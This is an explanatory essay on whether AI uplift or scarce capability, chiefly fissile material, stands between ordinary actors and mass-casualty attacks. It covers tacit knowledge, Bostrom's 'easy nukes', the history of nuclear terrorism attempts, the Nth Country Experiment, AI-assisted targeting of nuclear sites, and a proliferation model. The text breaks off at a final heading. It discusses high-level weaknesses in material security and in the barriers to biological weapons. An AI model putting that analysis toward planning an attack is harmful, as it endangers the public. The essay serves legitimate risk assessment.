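# Scarce Capability or AI Uplift: What Stands Between Ordinary Actors and a Mass-Casualty Attack

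## What does it mean to say that a catastrophe requires scarce capability?

A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill large numbers of people. Discussion of the worst cases centres on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which have mostly belonged to governments. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), nine states had nuclear weapons, and he could name no non-state actor (a person or group that does not act for a government) that had ever had one. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, explain technical subjects to anyone who asks, which has raised the question of how far a lack of knowledge has kept such weapons from non-state actors.

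Even if an AI system could correctly explain everything about a nuclear weapon to any member of the public, that person would still need fissile material, the specially produced uranium or plutonium without which no nuclear explosive works. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), gives the usual view that enough information may already be public for a non-state group to attempt a crude device, so the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material.

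A scarce capability is a material, skill, facility or organisation that an attack needs and that very few actors can obtain, such as fissile material. If a catastrophe requires scarce capability, attackers still need at least one such thing, and no amount of explanation can substitute for it. This claim looks strong for nuclear weapons, but whether it holds for other weapons depends on what is scarce.

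### Six kinds of barrier

A barrier is anything an attacker must overcome for an attack to succeed. Materials, written knowledge, tacit knowledge, organisation, secrecy and intent are all barriers, and information affects them very differently.

Information from an AI model has the least direct effect on materials and equipment, because describing a substance doesn't supply it, but it does have indirect effects. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in AI models, addresses the objection that supplies and equipment are the "true" bottleneck in biology. It replies that automation and outsourcing may lower that barrier whatever AI does, and that some knowledge helps people get past obstacles to equipment and supplies. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that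 nuclear security depends in part on attackers not knowing how particular materials and facilities are protected. Information might therefore help someone get at material that others have made.

A chatbot most obviously lowers the barrier of access to written knowledge, though how much depends on what people could already find. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone, and cited a US commission on biotechnology that had reached the same view in January 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, agreed that much of the information is online but wrote that AI systems let novices find it and fit it to their situation faster than searching does.

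The hardest case is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Nicolò Miotto, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, blames the lack of it for the failure of the biological weapons effort of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with considerable resources. If tacit knowledge were by definition impossible to put into words, no language model could supply any of it. But the term covers several different things, as *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) explains:

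- "Somatic" knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of handling a laboratory pipette. An AI assistant may leave this largely untouched.
- "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that practitioners make and seldom write down, although they could. An assistant might well pass these on.
- "Communal" knowledge arises where several specialisms meet, so that no single person has all of it. A model that draws on many disciplines could lower this barrier too.

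Developers already test models for tacit knowledge. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used unpublished multiple-choice questions, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, whose answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field or has not tried the procedure. The existence of such a test shows that some tacit knowledge can be written down, but multiple-choice questions cannot test manual skill. Outside weapons research, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) claims that models can learn patterns from experts' decisions, including patterns the experts struggle to articulate, and state them as steps for novices. That claim is about decisions and does not extend to manual skill.

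Organisation means money, premises, labour, and people who can work together for months without quarrelling or informing on one another. Advice from a model can replace some of the specialists, but not the money, premises or physical labour. If a model fills in for two specialists, a project that needed four may need only two, and a smaller group is easier to hold together.

An attacker also has to stay undiscovered for as long as the preparation takes. Miotto observes that consulting online tutorials and exchanging technical material are warning signs that expose plotters to the police. A chatbot could remove some of the go-betweens, but whether it also removes the warning signs depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Users reach a hosted model only through a company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut it off. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained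 parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see what happens afterwards.

Miotto writes that intelligence agencies mainly weigh an actor's intent and ability. Technical information affects ability, but it gives nobody a reason to kill strangers. Few people want to do so, and this may be one of the more important protections against an attack, particularly if, as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues, the people with the skill seldom have the motive.

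### Uplift, marginal risk and bottlenecks

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than the same actor could achieve without it, so measuring it requires a baseline. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies as comparisons between people who have access to a model and people who have a relevant alternative, such as the internet alone. Even a flawless answer from a model provides no uplift if the person would have done just as well with a search engine.

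Much of the debate is about uplift to ordinary actors, meaning people or small groups without specialist training, state backing or large funds. The same model may help a beginner a great deal and a trained virologist only a little, or it may help the virologist more because only the virologist knows what to ask.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists from other tools and sources, including other models. So if five comparable models are already in circulation, a sixth may add almost nothing, even though the six together have raised the risk a good deal.

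A bottleneck is the barrier that limits the whole attempt however far the other barriers fall. Suppose a washing machine no longer drains and its owner has never repaired anything. A chatbot works out from a photograph that the pump has failed and explains how to replace it. If a nearby shop sells the pump, then diagnosis was the bottleneck, and the chatbot has made the owner able to fix the machine. If the manufacturer stopped making the pump years ago and no other fits, the chatbot provides the same uplift in understanding, but the machine stays broken. Even when the pump is available, the chatbot's marginal contribution is small if a free video would have taught the owner the same repair.

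The example also shows how a test can mislead. An examiner who asked the owner to name the faulty part would record a large improvement but wouldn't learn whether anyone could buy a pump.

### Where the two sides disagree

People who think about AI and mass-casualty weapons tend towards one of two positions, which can be called the scarcity view and the expertise view.

On the scarcity view, physical and organisational obstacles protect the public whatever a chatbot says. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that access to information is one part of a chain, and that no harm follows until somebody has physically made, tested and released something. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see obtaining equipment and regulated materials, and carrying out complex procedures, as serious challenges for novices. In the nuclear case, the Frontier Model Forum says the principal bottleneck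 is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge, and suggests that it may make more sense to concentrate on testing and strengthening the security of facilities than on AI capabilities. The Forum is an association of AI developers, who have an interest in that conclusion. VCDNP, which does not sell AI models, gives the same account of the bottleneck, but the two organisations jointly ran the workshops behind the Forum's paper, so their views are not fully independent.

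The expertise view holds that, for some attacks, materials have become easier to get, while people who know how to use them have remained scarce. Amodei gives the fullest statement of this view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He says that molecular biology has lowered the barrier to biological weapons, especially for materials, but that an attack still takes an enormous amount of expertise, which AI could supply. He worries less about models reciting facts than about a model spending weeks or months helping an average person through a process that keeps going wrong, much as technical support helps someone who does not understand computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence for this view. In its tests, access to models raised novices' performance substantially, often to expert level or beyond, and it infers that models may be lowering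 one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons. However, the tasks were done on computers, so the results do not show whether models would help novices as much with laboratory work.

These views conflict less than their advocates sometimes suggest. Someone can hold the scarcity view about nuclear weapons and the expertise view about biological ones, because the main barrier can differ from weapon to weapon. The dispute is over how much of the remaining difficulty in biology and chemistry comes from a lack of knowledge that can be put into words. The finding that models add nothing to a search engine applies to the models of 2024, and better models can overturn it. Better models would not change the fact that text does not supply materials, though easier access to materials or better laboratory automation could make that fact matter less.

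### Joy's contrast

The argument predates chatbots. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. The essay compared the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century with those of the twenty-first. Joy wrote that building nuclear weapons had required, "at least for a time", both raw materials that were effectively unavailable and highly protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to need large-scale activities. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result.

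He thought two other differences made the danger worse. Governments had developed the older weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had every incentive to spread them. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a tiny self-replicating machine might also multiply after its release, so the damage would no longer depend on how much the attacker had made.

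Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, and twenty-six years later there are none. He was closer on genetics, but his phrase "knowledge alone" did not separate published knowledge from the skill to use it. Amodei quotes Joy's warning with approval but still has to explain why nobody has carried out the kind of attack Joy described. His explanation is that biology still required rare skill after the materials had become easier to find. Joy treated robots as a danger in themselves, whereas the present worry is that machines could teach people the skill they lack.

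### Bostrom's easy nukes

Bostrom draws the same contrast by imagining that the scarcity had never existed. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Using it for a weapon turned out to require material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a certain arrangement.

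In Bostrom's scenario, secrecy fails because Szilard can only persuade other physicists not to publish by telling them why, which spreads the secret. If he doesn't tell them, they continue their research, and before long any inventive science student can work it out. If a government banned nuclear physics, excluded researchers would guess at the reason, and some would guess correctly. Controlling the materials would also fail, because metal is everywhere and old window panes would remain for decades after a ban on glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what happens destroy cities. Bostrom's optimistic ending has harsh punishments and constant surveillance, while in his pessimistic ending order collapses altogether.

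Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small fraction of people who would act to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The expected number of attackers is roughly the number of people able to attack multiplied by the share who would want to. If everyone alive were able and one person in ten million were willing (an invented figure), there would be about 800 attackers. If only a few thousand people were able, the same share would give an expected number far below one.

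The damage each attack does matters as well as how easy it is to carry out. Bostrom compares a "moderately easy" nuclear device, which is bulky, has a small yield and takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, with a biological agent that takes the same effort and kills billions. The nuclear device might leave most cities standing, though it would make a well-funded terrorist group much more dangerous. The biological agent would probably end civilisation within a few years. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Attacks could kill many thousands of people and still fall well below that threshold.

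The thought experiment makes a good case that people have been safe from privately made nuclear weapons because such weapons are hard to make, and that neither secrecy nor general goodwill would have been enough alone. It gives much weaker support to the idea that AI could bring about "easy nukes." Knowledge becomes the last barrier only because Bostrom changes the physics so that every household has the ingredients. A chatbot that explains real nuclear weapons does not make their ingredients easier to get. The comparison fits only a weapon whose materials are already common and whose other barriers are already low. Whether such a weapon exists is an empirical question for biologists and chemists.

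The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts a broader claim often associated with Bostrom's paper, that technology steadily enables smaller groups to do more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or anything else, and he warned that planning around very unlikely extremes can lead to bad policy. This is a fair complaint against anyone who treats "easy nukes" as a forecast, but Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom does not. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology can be discovered, and adds only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that none can.

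## What has kept non-state groups from carrying out a nuclear attack?

No non-state group has ever set off a nuclear explosion, and there is no public evidence that any has had enough fissile material to try. Only a small share of natural uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and raising that share enough for a bomb (enrichment) takes a large, specialised plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so governments make it in reactors and then use another kind of plant to separate it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. Only states, and companies working under their licence, have built such plants.

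A group that cannot make its own fissile material has to get it from a stock that a state controls. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that at the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Nearly nine-tenths of the uranium is in weapons or available for weapons programmes, so the militaries of nuclear-armed states hold it. States without nuclear weapons have only about 4 tonnes of the uranium. Most of the plutonium is outside weapons programmes, mainly in Britain, France and Russia.

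International safeguards or monitoring cover less than a tenth of this material, according to IPFM's figures. Safeguards are also a form of accounting, meant to reveal a government diverting material to weapons. Each state is responsible for protecting its own material from theft.

### Four kinds of attack

"Nuclear terrorism" covers attacks that differ enormously in difficulty and in how many people they could kill. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, distinguish four kinds in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024).

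| Kind of attack | What the attackers need | Difficulty | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's own weapon, stolen or handed over | A complete weapon and a way past its built-in controls | Extreme | The greatest of the four |
| An improvised nuclear device | Enough fissile material and a team able to build with it | Very high, mainly because of the material | Possibly tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths in a major city |
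| A radiological device | Radioactive material of the sort used in medicine and industry | Much lower | Few deaths or none, but costly contamination and widespread fear |
| Sabotage of a nuclear facility | Access to a protected site or its systems | High for outsiders | Anything from a shutdown to a release that harms people nearby |

States' nuclear weapons are reliable and powerful, but many have controls that prevent unauthorised use. All American weapons have them, while little is publicly known about the controls on other countries' weapons. Thieves who could not set off a stolen weapon might still try to remove its fissile material. An improvised device would be less reliable and might go off by accident while its makers were working on it. Its explosion would be smaller and less predictable than that of a state's weapon, but could still destroy much of a city centre.

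Radiological devices expose people to radiation without a nuclear explosion. A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material, and an exposure device is a hidden source that irradiates people who pass by. Hospitals and industrial firms worldwide use suitable sources, and some owners have abandoned theirs. In 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a small package of explosive and radioactive material in a Moscow park. He said he wanted to show what his side could do. The National Academies expect such a device to close several city blocks, do lasting economic damage and possibly kill some people. They consider this kind of attack likelier than a nuclear explosion, but it would rarely cause mass casualties.

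Sabotage of a nuclear facility is harder to classify, because the damage depends on what the saboteur reaches. In August 2014 somebody sabotaged Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, which shut down automatically. The National Academies found that knowledgeable insiders have sabotaged nuclear facilities, though rarely. In the few publicly reported cases where hackers got into such facilities, they mostly took company or employee data.

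People often use "nuclear terrorism" to mean both radiological attacks and nuclear explosions. Those who say the materials are widely available probably mean radiological sources, while those who warn of hundreds of thousands of deaths mean a nuclear explosion. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material is an obstacle only to the explosion.

### A state has to help, or fail

Congress ordered the National Academies study in 2021, and its committee worked for 18 months with access to classified information. The committee did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon or an improvised device. States control almost all nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise, so the committee concluded that a terrorist organisation could succeed only if a state helped it, lost control of its weapons or material, or collapsed.

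These routes are very unequal. A complicit government would have to give its most valuable weapon, or the material for one, to people it could not control, and hope that nobody traced it. The National Academies regard nuclear forensics, the study of a weapon's characteristics to work out who made it, as an important deterrent. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that a guilty state would have little chance of staying anonymous, since few states have both the material and a history of sponsoring terrorists. The National Academies committee still thought that war, political instability, corruption or a financial crisis might give a state reasons to help, and that a state might try to disguise the source.

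The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is a partial precedent for the failure of a nuclear state. It left weapons and material scattered across a country that could no longer pay its guards properly. The United States spent years helping its former enemy secure them, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained a weapon. The committee says something similar might happen if, for example, Pakistan's economy collapsed or the Kim regime fell in North Korea.

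The failure of a state's controls is the broadest of the three conditions, since it would cover a theft from a single badly run site in an otherwise stable country. This makes the finding less comforting than it first sounds. It implies that terrorists' chances depend on how well governments protect their nuclear weapons and materials, even if no government is willing to help them.

### Is the material getting safer?

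For about 25 years after the Cold War, governments reduced the number of places from which someone could steal highly enriched uranium. Russia blended 500 tonnes of it down into fuel for civilian reactors under an agreement with the United States. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2016, updated 2025), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, counts 30 countries, plus Taiwan, that have given up all their civilian highly enriched uranium. At least 94 research reactors that once used such material have either closed or switched to another fuel.

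The trend has since weakened. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and made the material available to industry. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement that required both countries to dispose of plutonium from their weapons programmes. IPFM describes the wider effort to eliminate such material as stalled.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material. NTI (2026) reported in September that the countries with the most responsibility for nuclear security were pulling back on it as the risks grew, although others were doing more. Twenty-two countries hold enough weapons-usable material to appear in its main ranking. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권*, the United States fell ten points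 to 66 out of 100, the largest drop NTI has recorded for any country, and Russia fell seven points to 47. North Korea came last with 25.

The American score fell mainly because NTI judged that the White House had weakened the independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear sites. That is a reason to worry about future standards, but it does not show that any particular store of material has become easier to rob. The index relies on public information about laws, policies and conditions, and the details of how a site is protected are mostly secret.

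Records of lost and stolen material give a more direct measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, collects these reports from governments. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, 359 of which probably involved trafficking or malicious use. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents and thought three probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Most incidents involve radioactive sources that could not produce a nuclear explosion. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993*, which used earlier figures, put nuclear material (a category that includes ordinary uranium) at 14 per cent of the total and declining. These reports are not evidence of a busy market in bomb material, but they include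 only what governments have noticed and chosen to report.

Iran is the most serious open case. Inspectors have not returned to the enrichment sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade before the attacks. In November 2026 the agency told its member states that it had lost track of this stock more than a year earlier and could not rule out that some had been diverted, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency called its lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

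Because of the war, outsiders can't say where a large stock of Iranian material is, and if some of it went missing, they might not find out for a long time. None of this shows that anyone has stolen the material, and the agency's main fear is that the Iranian state might use it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Even if material is the bottleneck, the difficulty of designing a weapon could add protection, and the American government once tried to find out how much. In the early 1960s its analysts used the term "Nth country problem" for the spread of nuclear weapons to an unknown number of further states. In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the country's two nuclear weapons design centres, hired two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, for the project. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

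The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). The weapon had to be powerful enough to matter militarily and to change a small country's standing with its neighbours.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, the physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. They had a final design after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory tested it on paper in April 1967.

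The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. According to a State Department notice from the time, the men had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, had told them their design would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) questions whether the experiment produced a workable bomb design. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation before its release. In the remaining text, the reviewers write that their calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success, but accepts that outsiders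 can't call it a failure either.

The records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 count somewhat against him, because they include a report of briefings at which Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded. But the laboratory was judging its own project, and the technical reasons for its verdict are still secret. The safest reading is that three very good physicists made a lot of progress using library books, though outsiders cannot tell exactly how much.

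Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and said that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to transfer than documents. That is a point about tacit knowledge, although nobody in the experiment had to apply any in hands-on work.

The experiment left out nearly everything that comes after the design. The three young physicists managed the design, but they never had to obtain fissile material, make a component or assemble anything. They were also working for an imaginary government, which could run factories openly on its own territory and hire whomever it liked. An appendix to the laboratory's report identified plutonium production as the major expense. It estimated that the plants would cost about 60 million dollars to build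 at the prices of the time, cost around 10 million dollars a year to run, and need a staff of several hundred.

Wellerstein adds that the experiment provides little evidence either way about what terrorists could do. Livermore asked for a weapon that would serve a state's military purposes, whereas a terrorist group might accept a much smaller and less predictable explosion. That could make the group's design problem easier than the one Dobson and Selden worked on, but the group would still need fissile material.

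### Where Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda stopped

Two groups with money, followers and an interest in mass killing are known to have looked for a way round this barrier.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and outside estimates put its assets at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In the early 1990s it recruited heavily in Russia, where the Soviet collapse had left nuclear workers poor and controls weak. The notebooks of a senior member, Kiyohide Hayakawa, contained a question about the price of a nuclear warhead, but there is no sign that anyone sold him one. In 1993 the cult also bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia and took an interest in the uranium there. Uranium ore needs extensive processing before it can be used in a weapon, and Aum had no means of enriching it. The cult put its main effort into chemical and biological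 weapons instead.

Aum's failure suggests that money and scientists are not enough for a nuclear attack. The cult looked for a corrupt seller in the country with the most nuclear material, at what was probably the best time in history to find one, and got nothing it could use. The controls may have worked better than people feared, or the cult may have searched badly. Its leaders were erratic and impatient, and a more disciplined group might have persisted.

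Al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons lasted longer. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, testified in a New York court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. Nobody has shown that the sellers had anything of value, and many analysts suspect a swindle. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden and his deputy met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. Neither scientist had designed weapons, and accounts of the meeting suggest that the conversation returned to the problem of getting nuclear material. The National Academies add that al-Qaeda tried to steal such material and recruit scientists, and that it carried out explosive tests in Afghanistan with inert substances in place of fissile material.

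The American invasion later that year cost al-Qaeda its bases and scattered its leaders, so it is impossible to say how far the project would have gone otherwise. As far as the public record shows, al-Qaeda had ambition, some advice and some preliminary tests, but no fissile material. A 2005 RAND study of the two groups by Sara Daly, John Parachini and William Rosenau also found that neither had acquired a nuclear weapon or the material for one.

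### What if a group did get the material?

Experts disagree much more about what would happen after a successful theft. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, took an alarming view in *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe* (2004). He believed that a nuclear attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not unless governments changed course. He was also the clearest of these writers that fissile material was the bottleneck, and argued that governments should guard every store of it as carefully as the gold in Fort Knox.

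Matthew Bunn, also at Harvard, made the technical case with Anthony Wier in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction: How Difficult?* (2006). A state wants weapons that are safe to store, fit on a missile and work predictably every time, but terrorists could do without those features. Bunn and Wier thought the job would not be easy, but that a sophisticated and well-organised group might manage a crude device if it had the material. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, had already written in 1977 that a small group could possibly design such a device, and the National Academies still cite that assessment.

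John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the obstacles are close to prohibitive. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he counts about twenty hurdles that a nuclear plot must clear. The plotters must find people willing to betray their employers and must trust them completely, in a trade full of swindlers and undercover police. Then they must get the material away while a government hunts for it. They need skilled people who will give up their ordinary lives for months, work in secret and never talk. Failure at almost any point ends the attempt. Mueller also doubts that terrorists want nuclear weapons as much as others assume. He points to records on a captured al-Qaeda computer that showed a budget of only a few thousand dollars for unconventional weapons, most of it for chemical ones.

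Bunn's side has an answer to the list of hurdles. A long list makes any project look hopeless, including many that people complete. Plotters who fail to bribe one guard may try another, and a group that has already recruited an insider has dealt with several of Mueller's hurdles at once. Bunn also stresses that when police have seized stolen weapons-usable material, the owners had usually not reported it missing. If the owners do not know about a theft, there will be no hunt for the thieves. (Both men have tried to turn their arguments into probabilities, with very different results.)

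Mueller can reply that those seizures support him too. The known thieves were mostly opportunists who took small amounts and then looked for a buyer, who was often an undercover police officer. No confirmed case connects such a thief with a terrorist group capable of building a weapon.

The ten years covered by Allison's forecast passed without an attack. That counts against the forecast, but less against the rest of his argument, because the forecast assumed that governments would not do what he recommended, and they did much of it. Mueller thinks the risk of an attack was always low. The absence of an attack doesn't show which of them is right, since both accounts predict it.

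Bunn's claim seems to me more modest and better supported than Mueller's on the narrower question of whether a group with enough material could build a device.

His argument requires only one capable group to succeed once, whereas Mueller's requires every such group to fail. The National Academies take a position between the two, judging that building the device would be challenging and the result unreliable, but that expertise is not the most significant barrier. Selden, who had done the design work, thought decades later that a terrorist group could manage it if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources. So even the pessimists are describing an organised, well-funded group with specialists and stolen material, which is far more capable than an ordinary actor.

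## Could AI weaken the barriers to a nuclear attack?

An AI system cannot make fissile material, so it could only weaken the main barrier indirectly. It might help thieves reach material that a state already holds, or help a government produce new material without other countries noticing. It might also help with building the weapon, the stage experts disagreed about most even before chatbots existed.

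### Getting at the material

During 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and VCDNP held a series of workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts, funded by the Forum. The participants excluded weapon design from the start because assessing how much a model helps with it requires highly classified knowledge. They considered whether AI could help someone steal material usable in a nuclear device, or sabotage a civilian nuclear site badly enough to cause severe harm. They discussed these questions but did not test any models.

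The Forum concluded in its January 2026 research update that material is the principal bottleneck. This was more a premise of the workshops than a finding, since it was a reason for studying site security.

Sites that hold such material have several independent layers of protection, with the strictest around the most dangerous material. AI could most plausibly erode the secrecy about how these layers work. The experts were concerned that a model might piece together scattered public information about a site, draw up and refine a plan, or produce convincing deceptions aimed at the staff, though all three capabilities are theoretical so far. The civilian nuclear industry has long published a great deal about its safety and operations. People once had to request many of those documents and read them one by one, but a model can go through all of them quickly.

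The Forum therefore describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats rather than a source of new ones. It adds that the same three capabilities would matter for attacks on other critical infrastructure.

Case Lackner and Kara (2025) give VCDNP's account of the same discussions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They expect AI to help mainly with choosing a target and planning, and less with the attack itself, because attackers would probably still have to get inside the most dangerous sites. Some participants doubted that the newest models add much even to planning, since earlier ones could already sift large amounts of data. Nobody at the workshops measured how much risk the newest models add beyond earlier ones.

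The two organisations differ slightly on who should act. The Forum sees substantial uncertainty about which industry is best placed to add protection, but suggests concentrating on the sites. Case Lackner and Kara want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information, but think the nuclear security community will have to do most of the work, partly because anybody can disable the safeguards on an open-weight model. A power station has to be secure against people using the least careful developer's model.

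The experts' view that AI would speed up an attempt more than it would transform one is reasonable, because a better plan doesn't remove guards or walls. But it is only an opinion, and speed could matter a good deal at a badly run site. The public has no way of knowing how many of those there are.

### Building with it

Knowledge was a weak barrier to nuclear weapons even before AI, as Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He writes that the Manhattan Project scientists understood before their first test that the bomb had no essential "secret" they could keep to stop other countries from building one. Governments have since concentrated on controlling materials. CITP Blog's *AI "Born Secret"?* recounts how a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle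 Phillips, designed a weapon on paper from public information in 1976, and the government classified his work.

A paper design needs much more work to become a working device, and AI might help with that work. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year asking specialists what they expect, using interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and a Pentagon agency funded the study.

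The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Most thought specialised AI tools could help with simulation and design if they had good data, but the best data on nuclear weapons is classified. Publicly available chatbots also make plausible mistakes, which an untrained user may not recognise. Several respondents said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

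That remark doesn't account for the months of patient help that Amodei worries about in biology. Such help is less of a threat in the nuclear case because a group with one stolen batch of fissile material would have little chance to learn by trial and error, while a beginner in biology can often repeat a failed experiment. It could still matter for parts of the work that don't involve the scarce material.

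Bajema and Zarka published the survey in September 2025, and it records expectations rather than results, which limits its value as evidence about the present. They warn that their assessment could change quickly, especially if AI systems start to control capable robots or match human knowledge in every field. Neither change would provide a small group with fissile material, but both could reduce the number of specialists needed by a group that already had it.

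### Why a government has more to gain

AI advice on making fissile material helps governments more than ordinary actors. A government has the territory, industry, money and trained staff to build the plants that make the material. If an AI system helps its engineers run such a plant more efficiently, the government gets more material. The same advice is useless to an ordinary actor, who has no plant. Bajema and Zarka add that rich states can train their own models on secret data, while small groups mostly have to use commercial or free models.

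A government building a nuclear bomb in secret runs the risk that inspectors, satellites or foreign spies might find its plants before the weapon is ready. AI could help the government hide those plants, but it could also help others find them.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model of this contest. They give concealment a score, P, and detection a score, D. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

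RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Concealment (P) here includes the help a state gets from AI, 3D printing and simulation software. Detection (D) includes inspections, satellite images and intelligence. The model starts in 2025 with P at 20 and D at 50, which reflects a consensus that detection is well ahead. The scores have no natural unit, and nobody has measured them.

P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

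P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate, g, reflects the assumption about AI. P at first doubles about every three years in the slow case, every 25 months in the middle case and every seven months in the fast case. Detection improves in jumps because governments have tended to upgrade monitoring after a crisis. D gains five points in year three and four more in year seven. Allison and Herzog also model a "moonshot", a programme of early investment that adds 32 points by year six and makes detection more sensitive to each point of advantage.

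The table gives the chance of at least one secret weapons programme going undetected within ten years, assuming that states begin such programmes at a rate of one every twenty years. If concealment is far ahead of detection, each programme has only a 10 per cent chance of discovery. In a further version, this lead also tempts more states to try, and the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold.

| Growth of concealment | Usual detection | Moonshot | Usual detection, tempted states | Moonshot, tempted states |
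|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Middle | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, they think governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

### How much of the result comes from the assumptions?

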